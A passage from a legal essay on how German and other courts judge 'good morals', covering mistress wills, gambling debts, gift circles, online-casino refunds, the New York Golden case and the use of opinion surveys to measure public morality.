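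Shared sexual morals alone therefore cannot explain the German rulings, since English judges condemned the same relationships but enforced the wills. German judges could void a will under the good-morals clause, § 138, while English judges did not use the law in this way. But the clause alone cannot explain the rulings either, because its wording was the same in 1910, 1968 and 1971, and the courts reached very different results with it. The judges had changed their view of what the clause required.

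It is doubtful that all fair and just thinkers shared this view. The Reichsgericht had treated unmarried testators more leniently than the Federal Court of Justice did in 1968, and both the press and the legal profession criticised the 1968 judgment. Press criticism does not show what most Germans thought, and many may have agreed with the judges, but the court did not base its judgment on evidence of public opinion. By treating marriage as an institution that the spouses' own wishes could not affect, it came close to its criminal decision of 1954, in which it had derived sexual morality from an objective moral law. The legal order also offered little support for the strict line, because it already protected close relatives from disinheritance through the compulsory share.

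### The French reversal

French courts also used to strike down gifts made to begin, continue or reward an adulterous relationship. The Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, gave up this position in February 1999, when it held that a gift does not offend good morals merely because the giver wants to maintain an adulterous relationship with the recipient. In October 2004 its full court confirmed that a gift made in the context of adultery is not void for immorality.

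The French court went further than the German one. In Germany, a will is in theory still void if the relatives prove that the testator only wanted to pay for sex. German judges kept the old moral judgement but made it almost impossible to apply. Since the French rulings, relatives in France gain nothing by proving that the testator wanted the affair to continue. The French solution is more honest, because judges do not have to repeat a condemnation they do not intend to enforce. A later German court could also revive the old condemnation by easing the burden of proof again.

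### Which date's morality?

A testator's circumstances or public morality may change between the day he writes his will and the day he dies. Thielmann treats these as separate problems. Suppose a married man makes his lover his heir, then divorces his wife, marries his lover and dies without making a new will. If the court judges the will by the circumstances in which he wrote it, his widow may lose her inheritance because she was once his mistress. In a second case, a man writes a will in favour of his lover in 1965, remains married to someone else and dies in 1985. His circumstances are the same, but by 1985 the courts have stopped presuming that a man who makes such a will is paying for sex.

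German courts generally judge contracts by the standards that applied when the parties agreed. One can argue that wills should follow the same rule, for three reasons. A testator can take legal advice about current standards but not future ones. The traditional test also concerns his motive, and he had that motive when he wrote the will. Finally, a void transaction has no effect from the start, so a later change of opinion cannot make it valid.

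The last argument is circular. A contract binds the parties as soon as they agree, whereas a will gives nobody any rights until the testator dies, and he can revoke it until then. The law could therefore wait until his death to decide whether the will is valid. The man in the second example could also have copied out his will word for word in 1984. The copy would have been valid, although neither the gift nor his reasons for it had changed. Under the date-of-writing rule, the woman loses because he did not know he had to do this.

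Two further arguments support judging the will as of the date of death. First, a court that refuses to enforce a will is using its authority now, so it needs a reason that still holds. Past condemnation of a woman's conduct is hardly a good reason to deny her an inheritance today. Second, the will's effects on the family, which German courts have emphasised since 1970, become clear only at death. A wife who depended on her husband when he made his will in 1965 may have her own pension by the time he dies in 1985, or she may have died before him.

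But judging a will by the morality of the date of death can be unfair to the testator if morality has become stricter since he wrote it. A bachelor who left his estate to his partner in 1932 had good reason to think the will was valid. If he died in 1968, a court applying that year's standard might have voided it. He could have rewritten the will in the meantime, but new wording would not have helped, because the court would have objected to his choice of beneficiary.

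A court could avoid both kinds of unfairness by voiding a will for immorality only if it offended good morals on both dates. Relatives might complain that every change of opinion works against them, but they would still keep their compulsory share. The rule is less attractive where a will wrongs a living person in a way that people did not recognise when the testator wrote it, for instance by making an inheritance depend on whom the heir marries. The heir then has a stronger claim to today's standards than the testator has to those of his own time.

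The date of the judgment is a third possibility, and it can fall years after the death if the heirs litigate. Using this date fits the idea that a court should act only on reasons that are still good, but it would reward whichever side gained from delay. Two women whose partners wrote the same will and died on the same day could get different results because one court worked faster.

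## Gambling debts and betting contracts

German courts used the good-morals clause to deny a prostitute her fee and a mistress her inheritance, but they seldom need it to deny a gambler his winnings, because the BGB has a separate rule for games and bets. That rule applies regardless of what decent people think of gambling.

### Debts that nobody can sue for

§ 762 BGB provides that a game or bet creates no obligation, so the winner cannot sue for his money. But a loser who has already paid cannot demand the money back on the ground that he never owed it. If two friends bet 100 euros on a football match, the loser can refuse to pay, but if he pays and regrets it the next morning, the winner keeps the money. The winner cannot enforce an IOU either, because § 762(2) extends the rule to promises that a loser makes to settle the debt.

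§ 762 rules out only the argument that there was no debt. A loser who can show some other defect, for instance that the winner cheated, may still recover his payment.

§ 763 makes an exception for lotteries and raffles that the state has approved. These contracts bind both sides, so the holder of a winning ticket can sue for the prize. German lawyers generally treat bets with licensed casinos and bookmakers the same way. Even if two lotteries have identical rules and odds, only one approved by the state creates a debt. The code thus made enforceability depend on the state's permission, whatever people thought of gambling.

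A court may therefore refuse to enforce a gambling contract on three grounds. The friends' bet is lawful, but under the code such agreements bind the parties only in honour. A contract with an online casino that has no German licence is void under § 134 because it breaches a statutory ban. A pyramid scheme in which most participants are bound to lose is void under § 138 because it offends good morals.

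The choice of ground matters most when money has already been paid. The friend who paid cannot get it back. If a contract is void under § 134 or § 138, § 812 BGB normally allows a person to reclaim what he paid without a legal basis. However, the second sentence of § 817 bars this claim if he himself broke the law or offended good morals by paying. Armgardt (2009), in *Die zweite Schenkkreisentscheidung des BGH als Ausgangspunkt für einen Paradigmenwechsel*, traces this bar to a Roman rule that favours whoever has the money when both sides have acted disgracefully. The recipient keeps the money, whether or not he deserves it, because the courts will not help a claimant who has put himself outside the law.

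### Gift circles

The Federal Court of Justice had to apply these rules to "gift circles" (*Schenkkreise*) in two identical judgments of 10 November 2005, which the article *Der Bundesgerichtshof und die Rückforderung von im Rahmen so genannter ‘Schenkkreise’ gezahlter Geldeinlagen* summarises. Participants at the bottom of a pyramid paid "gifts" to those at the top. The recipients then left, the people who had paid them moved up, and the new recipients had to find others to pay them. The claimants knew how the system worked. They each paid 1,250 euros, hoping to become recipients, and asked for their money back only when that failed.

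Most participants lose because each round needs many more people than the last. In a simplified circle, each recipient collects 1,250 euros from each of eight newcomers and leaves with 10,000. Those eight need 64 others to pay them, and the 64 need 512. The ninth round would require more than 134 million people, well above the population of Germany. Whenever recruitment stops, about seven eighths of those who have paid are in the last round and have lost their stake.

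The court held that the scheme was void under § 138 because the initiators made an almost certain profit while the great majority necessarily lost their money. It also allowed the claimants to recover their payments, although they had knowingly joined an immoral scheme. It reasoned that § 138 is meant to discourage such schemes, and that applying the bar on recovery in § 817 would defeat this purpose by letting the recipients keep their gains. § 762 did not bar recovery either, because the claimants relied on the scheme's immorality, not on its being a game.

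Armgardt reports that some local courts resisted the ruling, and that the legal scholar Schmidt-Recla wanted to limit refunds to people too inexperienced, in mathematics or in life, to foresee the collapse. The Federal Court of Justice rejected that limit in March 2008 and refused to examine how experienced each participant was. It also allowed claims against both the initiators and later participants who had reached the top, because otherwise a later recipient could have reclaimed his own payment while keeping everything that others had paid him. Players can now reclaim each payment made in the game.

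The court's main reason does not depend on widespread disgust, because most participants would lose even if gift circles became popular. But losses alone cannot make a scheme immoral, since most people who play a state lottery also lose, and § 763 makes their contracts binding. The better distinction is that a lottery player can win without harming anyone he knows, whereas a participant in a gift circle has to recruit other people to take over the losing places. This argument rests on critical morality, and most Germans would probably accept it if someone explained the arithmetic.

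### Refunds from online casinos

Claims against online casinos look similar, since the loser also wants back the stake he paid under a void contract. Rock (2025) says in *Rückzahlungsansprüche bei unerlaubtem Online-Glücksspiel* that such claims now make up most disputes in German gambling law.

Until July 2021, Germany banned online casino games everywhere except in Schleswig-Holstein, but the ban was not very effective. The gambling researcher Tobias Hayer estimates in dpa-AFX's *Müssen Anbieter illegale Glücksspiel-Verluste zurückzahlen?* (2026) that around 1,000 German-language websites offered online gambling at the time. Operators have since been able to apply for a German licence, but many had only a Maltese licence when the players now suing them lost their money.

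A player who sues argues that his contract breached the ban and was void under § 134, so the operator must return his stake. The operator can reply that § 817 bars the claim because the player also took part in illegal gambling, which is a criminal offence if done knowingly. According to heise online's *Austria*, which covers the history of the German cases, a decision in Giessen set the precedent for refunds. The courts that followed it drew on older rulings in which the Federal Court of Justice had declined to apply § 817 to people who did undeclared work. That court changed its position on undeclared work in 2014, which gave the operators an argument against refunds.

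Armgardt had already criticised the older rulings on undeclared work because the judges weighed which party deserved more protection. He thinks courts should set § 817 aside only if the purpose of the prohibition, or the need to deter others, requires it. The players have a good case under this test, because the ban was meant to keep them away from addictive games and an operator who could keep their stakes would have profited from ignoring it.

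However, refunds can also encourage gambling, because a player who keeps his winnings and recovers his losses takes no risk. One remedy is to let the operator reclaim winnings too, since a void contract gives neither side a right to the money. According to heise online, illegal online casinos in Austria are allowed to do this. But a casino would have to be well organised to pursue thousands of small winners, and winners who have spent the money may be unable to repay it.

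The operators also argued that, under European law, a company licensed in one member state should be free to offer its services in another. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-440/23* (2026) rejected this argument in April. The case concerned a player in Germany who had lost money on virtual slot machines and on bets on lottery draws between 2019 and 2021. The court held that Germany could ban these games even though it allowed others, and that EU law did not prevent German law from treating the contracts as void and ordering refunds. It also held that the later introduction of licences did not undermine the earlier ban, and it left the question of whether a player had acted in bad faith to national law.

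Two other European cases concern the limits of operators' liability. In January, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Urteil des Gerichtshofs in der Rechtssache C-77/24* (2026) established that an Austrian player whose Maltese operator had become insolvent could usually rely on the law of his own country when suing the operator's directors for damages. The other case, about sports betting, arose from questions that the Federal Court of Justice referred to the European court in July 2024. In the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General’s Opinion in Case C-530/24* (2026), Advocate General Nicholas Emiliou, who advises the European judges, thought an operator without the required licence may have to refund stakes, but not if defects in the licensing procedure prevented it from getting one and the authorities had assured it that they would not enforce the requirement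 in the meantime.

On 17 September 2026 the Federal Court of Justice heard a test case against Tipico Games. The claimant had lost about 10,000 euros between December 2020 and September 2022 and says he did not know the games were illegal. taz's *Streit um Online-Glücksspiel vor dem BGH* (2026) reports that the appeal court in Stuttgart had ruled in his favour a year earlier. Tipico's lawyer argued that the claimant needed no protection as a consumer because he had assigned his claim to a company that finances lawsuits. The claimant's lawyer replied that his dependence on such a company showed how much he needed protection.

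The judges indicated that they were inclined to treat the contracts as void and allow the refund. Their decision will affect many other players. dpa-AFX's *BGH prüft Erstattung von Verlusten bei Online-Glücksspielen* (2026) reports thousands of similar cases in German courts, about 300 of them at the Federal Court of Justice. The court plans to announce its judgment on 27 January 2027, according to EU-Infothek's *Online-Glücksspiel ohne gültige deutsche Lizenz* (2026).

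These disputes depend on whether the operator held a licence. If Tipico Games had held a German licence in 2022, the same player could have lost the same money on the same slot machine under a valid contract. Emiliou's exception shows this most clearly, because a fault in the licensing procedure could hardly excuse an operator whose contracts were immoral. Moral opinion matters earlier, when the law is made. The European court lets member states choose their own level of protection partly because their moral and cultural outlooks differ, so a parliament may ban online casinos because voters disapprove of them. A civil court can apply that ban without knowing whether voters disapprove.

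### A casino debt in New York

An American court had to decide what the public thought of gambling. Kelly (2002), in *Caught in the Intersection Between Public Policy and Practicality*, traces American law on gambling debts to Roman law and to the English courts' reading of the Statute of Anne, a 1710 gambling law. Both traditions severely limited or barred the enforcement of such debts.

In December 1960 Jack Golden, a New Yorker, spent six days at a hotel in Puerto Rico that ran a licensed casino. According to the New York Appellate Division's *Intercontinental Hotels Corp. v. Golden* (1963), he played dice on credit and refused to pay when he found out how much he owed. The hotel sued him in New York for $12,000, relying on a cheque and IOUs. Puerto Rican law allowed the hotel to sue for the debt, but New York law made gambling contracts void and running a casino a crime. The Appellate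 Division ruled for Golden, but the state's highest court reversed the decision five to two.

In *Intercontinental Hotels Corp. v. Golden* (1964), Judge Burke of the New York Court of Appeals started from the rule that a court should enforce a foreign contract unless it is "inherently vicious, wicked or immoral, and shocking to the prevailing moral sense". He looked for that moral sense in the "prevailing social and moral attitudes of the community". New York had legalised bingo and pari-mutuel betting on horse races, in which the winners share the pool of stakes, and there was a strong movement to allow betting away from the racetrack. Newspapers quoted the odds on ball games and printed the names of sweepstake winners. Burke concluded that informed New Yorkers objected only to unlicensed gambling, which was unsupervised and gave customers no assurance of fairness.

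Chief Judge Desmond, dissenting, also treated the law as evidence of public opinion but drew the opposite conclusion. The people of New York had amended their constitution to allow bingo and racetrack betting but had left casinos illegal. He thought they had seen an important difference between these kinds of gambling, and that a court should respect it. He added that 24 states allowed pari-mutuel betting but only Nevada licensed casinos, and that even in Nevada a casino could not sue for a gambling debt.

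Desmond had the better argument about what the amendments showed. Voting to allow bingo at the parish hall did not mean approving of casino dice games on credit, and if anything it suggests that voters wanted to keep casinos out. The newspapers Burke relied on are even weaker evidence of approval, since newspapers also print the details of murders. But an old prohibition may survive because nobody has bothered to repeal it, so the ban on casinos was not strong evidence of condemnation either.

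Burke also had reasons that did not depend on public opinion. He thought it unjust that a New Yorker could keep his winnings from a casino in Puerto Rico but refuse to pay his losses. He also pointed out that Puerto Rican judges could reduce a gambling debt, or refuse to enforce it, if the loss exceeded "the customs of a good father of a family". This standard, the Roman *bonus pater familias*, gave reckless gamblers more direct protection than New York's public morals did.

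### Does legalisation prove moral acceptance?

Burke's inference is that voters and their representatives would hardly permit something most of them condemned, so when they legalise it, the condemnation must have ended. This inference is tempting whenever judges have to apply a moral standard without direct evidence of public opinion. The Federal Court of Justice reasoned in much the same way about the Prostitution Act in 2006. The inference is strongest after a referendum on the practice itself, because the public has then at least answered a question about it.

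But a state may license what most people still condemn. The European court described the aim of German policy as steering gamblers towards supervised providers and fighting the black market. A voter could support that aim and still consider online slot machines a disgrace. She might think that the ban had failed to stop people gambling and that licensed operators at least have to follow rules that protect players. She might also want the tax revenue.

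Several legal systems have licensed gambling for long periods without enforcing the debts, so legalising gambling does not by itself make the contracts binding. Nevada did not change its law until 1983. In England, the Gaming Act 1845 made bets void, and they remained void after Parliament legalised betting shops in 1960. For more than forty years, neither licensed bookmakers nor their customers could sue over a bet. This changed only when section 335 of Britain's Gambling Act 2005 took effect in September 2007. A court can no longer refuse to enforce a contract merely because it relates to gambling, although a contract that is unlawful for another reason remains unenforceable.

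A weaker version of Burke's inference is more plausible. Legalisation suggests that most people do not find a practice so outrageous that the state must have nothing to do with it. This was nearly enough for Burke, who only had to show that the debt did not shock New Yorkers' moral sense. It would also be nearly enough under § 138 if, as von Tuhr thought, that section secures only a minimum of moral conduct. But legalisation is evidence only about the kind of gambling that the state has legalised, which in New York did not include casinos.

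Both judges also focused on what people thought of gambling, although the court had to decide whether to make a gambler pay. A strict Methodist may consider dice sinful and still believe that a man who has signed an IOU should honour it. Gamblers themselves have traditionally treated such debts as debts of honour, which a decent person pays because no court will force him to. The judges would have learned little from a survey of New Yorkers in 1964 unless respondents had also been asked whether Golden should pay.

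## How a court could find out what a society thinks

Burke and Desmond drew opposite conclusions about New York's morals from the same few facts. Hand had even less evidence in *Repouille* and admitted that he could not verify his view of public opinion. In 2000 the Berlin Administrative Court tried to do better by collecting evidence of what German society thought of prostitution before deciding whether the owner of Café Pssst could keep her licence.

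### The Café Pssst inquiry

The owner advertised the bar in newspapers with a slogan that promised more than good drinks. She kept in regular contact, by agreement, with the police units responsible for the red-light and drug scenes. Officials considered her unreliable under the Restaurants Act because, in their view, anyone who ran a bar and a brothel together promoted immorality.

According to the case note from the Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin, the court took "immorality" in the Act to mean an offence against good morals. It almost equated good morals with "public order", a term in German police law for the generally accepted social norms on which an orderly life together depends. The court treated these norms as a matter of fact. It had to establish which norms people actually recognised, not which ones they should, without passing moral judgement on the people involved.

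The judges first looked for a breach of written law and found none. A ban on advertising prostitution was still in force, but the police and prosecutors had stopped applying it. The criminal law punished the promotion of prostitution, but the court held that good working conditions alone could not amount to that offence. Nobody had claimed that the bar endangered minors, and complaints about noise were unproven.

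The court then turned to prevailing morality. In 1972 the Federal Constitutional Court had said that open-worded rules which interfere with basic rights are easier to accept if a formal procedure, subject to review by the courts, ensures that someone examines the decisive factors. No such procedure existed for good morals. In 1990 the Federal Administrative Court had named some indicators of the conviction that prevails in the legal community, including official practice, court rulings and the public's reactions to both. The Berlin judges went through these indicators and added others:

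- Court rulings still treated prostitution as immoral, but the judges thought that the administrative courts had only repeated themselves without looking for new evidence.
- Officials in practice tolerated discreet prostitution without accompanying crime.
- Press and television reports showed broad understanding for the owner and her campaign to have prostitution recognised.
- The governing parties had announced a bill, which became the Prostitution Act. Earlier bills had failed, but a substantial minority of the Bundestag had voted for them, so the judges concluded that even then the members as a whole had not clearly condemned prostitution.
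- Opinion polls showed acceptance, although the court stressed that polls alone cannot prove a consensus in a representative democracy.

Finally, after consulting the parties, the court wrote to 50 scholars, associations, trade unions and church bodies. It asked how society today judged, in social and ethical terms, prostitution that people practise freely, on their own responsibility and without accompanying crime. Of the 50, 17 answered, 11 replied that they could not give an opinion on behalf of their members, and 22 did not reply. The owner submitted another 14 statements from a survey that the women's representative in Kiel and prostitutes' associations had carried out in 1995 and 1996.

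The respondents treated prostitution as a fact of social life and supported the planned bill. They thought that if anything was immoral, it was a legal practice that put only the prostitutes at a disadvantage. Some objected to all prostitution on grounds of Christian ethics, but they considered the legal consequences separately and reached the same conclusion as the others. The court held that voluntary prostitution by adults, without accompanying crime, no longer offended good morals for the purposes of regulatory law, whatever people thought of it morally.

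### What the answers were worth

The 17 answers cannot show what Germans thought, because the court chose the recipients itself and only about a third of them answered the question. According to the case note, every statement called for legal and social equality for prostitutes, which is surprising when the higher courts still considered their trade immoral. If a fifth of the recipients had opposed equality, the chance of finding no opponent among 17 chosen at random would have been only about 2 per cent. Either opposition was rarer than that or opponents were less likely to reply.

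The eleven who declined to give an opinion may have been the most careful. A trade union can state its policy on wages because its members have voted on it, but they have probably never voted on prostitution.

The inquiry was more useful as a hearing, like those parliamentary committees hold when they invite associations to comment on a bill. Hearings are held to discover arguments and objections, so the number of replies matters less. The Christian respondents were the most likely to want the law to condemn prostitution, but they did not. Their replies are therefore better evidence than another favourable reply from an association that already supported reform.

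The wording of the question also influenced the answers. The court asked only about prostitution that women practise on their own free responsibility, which many critics say is rare. This restriction suited Café Pssst, and the court limited its ruling in the same way. But it makes the answers weak evidence of opinion on the trade as a whole. The question also did not specify whether recipients should give their own judgement or estimate society's, so a bishop might have answered with his church's teaching and a sociologist with survey results.

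The other indicators have weaknesses too. Officials may tolerate a brothel because it is easier to supervise than street prostitution. Journalists may have liked a woman who refused to hide behind a front man, without approving of her business. Court rulings are poor evidence of public opinion if judges take their view of it from earlier rulings. Most of the indicators pointed the same way for different reasons, so together they are more convincing than any one of them. But officials, journalists, members of parliament and association staff are more educated and more politically active than the average citizen, so the court may have measured their opinion rather than the public's.

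The case note agrees with the judgment but observes that the court decided more than the case required. The court had accepted that regulatory law covers only conduct that is visible from outside and can harm the public. A police inspector testified that the bar looked entirely normal, with a mixed clientele and women in ordinary clothes who did not approach anyone. The judges could have stopped there, since whatever lawfully happened in the back rooms disturbed nobody.

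The court also asked about prostitution, although nobody claimed that the owner was a prostitute herself. It needed to know what people thought of someone who runs a brothel where women work largely as they choose. The case note finds it plausible to reply that if prostitution is not immoral, running a brothel certainly cannot be. This does not follow, because many people have no objection to a woman who sells sex but despise anyone who makes money from her doing so.

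The note suggests that the judges may have wanted to undermine the doctrine that prostitution is immoral throughout German law. If so, a broad question suited that aim better than a narrow one. A court that gathers evidence for a wider purpose than the dispute before it acts more like a legislature, and parliament was about to deal with the matter anyway. Once the Prostitution Act was in force, the Berlin court no longer needed such an inquiry. The Local reports that in the 2009 brothel case, the judges visited the premises and found that only an inconspicuous name plate revealed the business.

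### Why civil courts do not ask

The prevailing view among German private lawyers is that the decency formula does not require a factual inquiry of this kind. Whether a contract is immoral is a question of law. The parties must prove what they agreed and in what circumstances, but the judge decides for herself whether this offends good morals, and a higher court can review her answer in full.

According to the Humboldt case note, civil judges applying § 138 start from enacted law and draw on values from outside it only as far as these belong to a basic consensus. Kischko accepts that researchers can to some extent establish which values people share, but he finds that legal method and the aims of legal and economic policy now usually count for more under the good-morals clauses than sociological considerations.

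This approach keeps litigation faster and cheaper than it would be if every dispute about a guarantee or a lease needed a survey. It also avoids the risk that two courts with different surveys reach opposite results on identical contracts. Public opinion would also add little in most cases under § 138, since a judge can decide without a poll whether, for example, a lender exploited a borrower's predicament.

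Treating the whole issue of good morals as one of law is harder to defend when the court itself relies on a claim about public opinion. In 1976 the Federal Court of Justice said that the public still regarded prostitution as immoral at its core. That was a factual claim, but under this approach the injured woman had no opportunity to disprove it. A court should let the parties contest such a claim if it needs it, and otherwise leave it out.

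German courts regularly accept surveys as evidence in trade mark disputes, for example to show how many consumers associate a colour with a particular company. The obstacle to using them under § 138 is therefore the prevailing understanding of the clause, not any technical difficulty.

### The Nebraska study

The law professor Julius Cohen and the sociologists Reginald Robson and Alan Bates tested how far the law agrees with moral opinion in *Parental Authority: The Community and the Law* (1958). They interviewed a representative sample of adults in Nebraska about the powers and duties of parents and compared the answers with state law. They asked, for example, whether the law should allow parents to treat a child's earnings as their own property, to keep a child from going to college or to disinherit their children.

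The public agreed with the law on only five of the 17 issues and disagreed on ten, and the other two results were ambiguous. Cowan (1959), in *Law, Morality, and Scientific Method*, lists the five as parents' power to supervise a child's earnings, their authority over gifts to the child, their right to refuse medical aid, and the duties of parents and children to support each other when in need. The researchers suggested that tradition affects lawmakers differently from the public, that few people press for changes in this area of law, and that lawmakers lack good ways of finding out what people think.

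The study gives judges reason to doubt that legislation is good evidence of morality. A judge who had inferred Nebraskans' views on parental authority from Nebraska's law would have been wrong more often than right. But most of the statutes in the study were old rules that nobody had recently debated. A recent statute that parliament passed after a public controversy, such as the Prostitution Act, is probably a better guide.

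The study also bears on whether a modern society has a common morality at all. It compared people by sex, age, religion, education, income, occupation, number of children, and whether they lived in town or the country, and found few significant differences, most of them small. This gives some support to Larenz, who believed that a consensus survives when people's views change. But a survey about parents and children in one American state in the 1950s is little evidence of what people in a large modern country think about sex or gambling.

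Cowan, a law professor who admired the project, doubted that it had measured morality. The authors treated nearly every opinion about what the law should be as a moral judgement, but regarded the number of signatures on a will as morally indifferent. Cowan saw no clear reason for the distinction, since the number of witnesses serves to prevent fraud. He thought each answer mixed a moral choice with political, economic, religious and personal ones, and he did not know how to separate them. A court applying the decency formula would have the same problem, because someone who wants a surrogacy contract to be void may find it indecent or may only expect it to cause expensive disputes.

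Cowan also explained that lawyers distrust surveys because nothing happens to a respondent who answers thoughtlessly. They take a statement seriously if the speaker has something at stake and an opponent can question him. Cohen and his colleagues partly met this objection by asking people for their reasons. Their study cost only eleven thousand dollars, and they had no money for the extra questions needed to measure how strongly people held their opinions. That strength matters under a good-morals clause, because mild disapproval is hardly a reason to void a contract.

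The legal philosopher Edmond Cahn objected more fundamentally that a moral decision in law belongs to the individual judge and that measurement would destroy it. Cowan thought the authors had not answered this directly. The objection is sound if it means that a judge should not simply adopt a poll's result. It does not show that she should remain ignorant of public opinion, least of all when the test she applies refers to what other people think.

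### Affairs and gambling in the polls

A judge can find figures on moral opinion without commissioning a survey. In 2013 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked people in 39 countries whether they personally considered various kinds of behaviour morally acceptable, morally unacceptable or not a moral issue. Its *Morality Interactive Topline Results* (2014) shows that 60 per cent of Germans considered it unacceptable for married people to have an affair, 11 per cent considered it acceptable and 26 per cent said it was not a moral issue. The figures for gambling were 31, 25 and 41 per cent respectively.

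*In 25-Country Survey, Americans Especially Likely To View Fellow Citizens as Morally Bad* (Evans, Lesage and colleagues, 2026) gives the newest figures, from interviews in 2025. The table shows the percentage of people who call each practice morally unacceptable (in the American survey of 2025, "morally wrong").

| Country | Affairs, 2013 | Affairs, 2025 | Gambling, 2013 | Gambling, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
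| Germany | 60 | 55 | 31 | 32 |
| France | 47 | 53 | 13 | 32 |
| Britain | 76 | 81 | 26 | 35 |
| Italy | 64 | 67 | 33 | 71 |
| United States | 84 | 90 | 24 | 29 |

German opinion of affairs has changed little, if at all. Evans and colleagues had about 1,200 respondents per country on average outside the United States, and chance alone can easily produce a four-point difference between two random samples of that size. Condemnation of affairs has risen in the other four countries. Evans and colleagues also find that the youngest adults are somewhat more likely than older people to condemn affairs, although older people are usually stricter about gambling, pornography and alcohol. Judges should therefore not assume that morals only become more permissive.

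German law does not follow these majorities. The courts uphold wills in favour of a mistress although most Germans condemn affairs, and they will not enforce an ordinary bet although only about a third condemn gambling. Pew asked about the affair and not about the inheritance, so its survey does not show that the courts went against public opinion when they gave up the old line on mistress wills. A respondent who thinks the dead man behaved badly may also think he was free to leave his money to anyone he liked, particularly if his wife receives her compulsory share.

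The evidence on sex before marriage is clearer. In 2013 only 6 per cent of Germans called sex between unmarried adults morally unacceptable, so no court today could reach the Grand Senate's 1954 result by appealing to what people think. This does not refute the Grand Senate's reasoning, because it declared that changes in opinion could not alter the moral law on this point.

Pew's Italian figures on gambling show the danger of relying on a single survey. A third of Italians called gambling unacceptable in 2013, and 71 per cent did in 2025. Opinion may have changed that much, or the two surveys may have differed in ways that affected the answers. A judge who had seen only one of them would have been confident about Italian morals, but her conclusion would have depended on which one she saw.

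### The average and the ideal

Surveys like Pew's assume that people can report a moral judgement separately from their impression of what is normal. Experiments by the American legal scholar Kevin Tobia, in *How People Judge What Is Reasonable* (2018), suggest that the two are hard to separate. He studied the word "reasonable", which has a role in English and American law similar to that of "fair and just" in the German formula. He asked some people for the average amount of something, others for the ideal amount, and others for the reasonable amount. The reasonable amount tended to lie between the average and the ideal.

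Suppose people believe that landlords take eight weeks on average to return a deposit and that two weeks would be ideal. Tobia's findings suggest that they would consider a reasonable period to be somewhere in between, perhaps five weeks. They would make some allowance for how landlords actually behave without fully accepting it.

If Germans understand "fair and just" in the same way, both the majority reading and the objective reading of the formula leave out part of its ordinary meaning. Hand's opinion in *Repouille*, which moved from generally accepted conventions to the views of virtuous persons, would then be less confused than it seems. But Tobia tested an English word and asked about amounts, whereas a judge under § 138 must decide whether a transaction is valid or void.

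His result also describes how people judge and does not show that courts should judge the same way. A standard that is partly an average falls when bad behaviour spreads. If landlords start taking twelve weeks, people may begin to find seven weeks reasonable, although tenants need their money as much as before. The Federal Court of Justice saw this danger in 1953, when it told judges to ignore abuses that had become common in particular circles.

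### Two European rulings on polls and consensus

European patent law has its own morality clause, which bars patents on inventions whose commercial use would offend public order or morality. In *Plant Genetic Systems* (T 356/93), a board of appeal of the European Patent Office had to apply the clause in 1995 to plants that a Belgian company had genetically modified to survive a herbicide. Greenpeace opposed the patent and cited a survey of Swedish farmers and a Swiss opinion poll, both of which showed opposition to this kind of technology or to patents on it.

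The board defined morality as the belief that some behaviour is right and other behaviour wrong, founded on accepted norms that are deeply rooted in European culture. It did not accept the polls as proof of such norms. It said that poll results can change quickly and unpredictably, and that they depend on the questions and on the choice and size of the sample. Surveys of a particular group, such as farmers, tend to reflect that group's interests and prejudices.

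Most of these objections apply only to bad surveys. A court can have the questions checked, draw a random sample and repeat the survey after a few years. The point about deep roots is stronger, because a single poll cannot show whether an opinion is generations old or a reaction to recent news. But the board had no better way of finding out what was condemned in European culture. It compared genetic engineering with traditional plant breeding, which people had long accepted, and saw no reason to regard the new technique as more immoral. That is a moral argument by analogy, and many Europeans at the time would have rejected it. The board found no breach of morality, but it refused the claims to the plants themselves because plant varieties are excluded from patents.

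The Court of Justice of the European Union took a different approach in 2020 in *Constantin Film Produktion v EUIPO* (C-240/18 P). A film company had applied to register the title of its comedy *Fack Ju Göhte* as a trade mark. The title spells an English insult the way a German speaker might pronounce it and directs it at the poet Goethe. The EU's trade mark office refused because the law excludes marks contrary to accepted principles of morality, and the EU's General Court agreed.

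The Court of Justice annulled the refusal. It held that the office must determine society's fundamental moral values by the social consensus at the time of its decision, and must judge the mark as a reasonable person with average sensitivity and tolerance would. The office must consider the words in context, not just in the abstract. That context includes legislation and official practice, public opinion and any evidence of how the public has reacted to the same or similar words. The film had been a great success, its title had apparently caused no controversy, young people had been allowed to see it, and the Goethe-Institut, which promotes the German language abroad, had used it for teaching.

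This list of evidence resembles the German one of 1990, but public reaction was more informative here than in Berlin. The title appeared on posters, where people who would never have seen the film could read it and complain. If few complained, most people probably tolerated it. The same argument would fail for a discreet brothel or a private will, because people cannot object to what they do not know about. Ticket sales alone would also have proved little, since plenty of people pay for things that their neighbours find disgusting.

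### What a survey can establish

A court can learn from a good survey how many people give a particular answer to a specific question at a given time. Surveys are most useful for testing a court's claim about public opinion. Suppose judges say that all decent people condemn wills that leave property to a mistress, but 45 per cent of a representative sample would uphold such a will. The judges must then either withdraw the claim or explain why people who would uphold the will are not decent.

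In a case about a will, interviewers could describe the family, the length of the affair and the compulsory share, and then ask whether the woman should receive what the man left her. They could ask for reasons, as the Nebraska researchers did, so that the court could identify answers based on a factual mistake. They could also ask how certain people are. A court could bring randomly chosen citizens together to discuss the case before they answer, which would come close to Devlin's man in the jury box. Asking a language model would be cheaper, but the court would still need a survey to check the answer.

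Even with the best survey, the judge must decide whose opinion counts and, for an old will, which year's opinion to use. If she chooses 1965 and nobody asked the right question that year, she can no longer find out what people would have said.

The judge also has to decide how much agreement short of unanimity is enough, because no statute or leading judgment sets a threshold. If 55 per cent of a well-informed sample would deny a woman her legacy and 45 per cent would let her keep it, the judge still has to decide whether that majority is a reason to void the will.

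## Constitutional values as the measure of good morals

A better survey measures public opinion more accurately, but that opinion may be one no court should enforce. German lawyers had seen something close to this under National Socialism. After the war they looked for a measure of good morals that would hold even if most people turned against it, and West German lawyers found one in the Basic Law of 1949.

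### One clause under two dictatorships

The National Socialists used § 138 BGB without changing its wording. In *Die Anwendung der zivilrechtlichen Generalklauseln (§§ 242, 138 BGB) durch die Rechtsprechung*, Anstötz (2023) describes how a Berlin court voided an adoption as early as September 1933 because its purpose was to give a man of Jewish descent a German-sounding name. In its 1936 ruling on the "healthy feeling of the people" (RGZ 150, 1), the Reichsgericht equated that feeling with the National Socialist world view. East German judges also kept using the clause. In a judgment published in 1952, about toys intended for resale in West Berlin, a court held that the views of fair and just thinkers depend on class. It applied what the mass of working people considered fair, which it inferred mainly from the will of their state.

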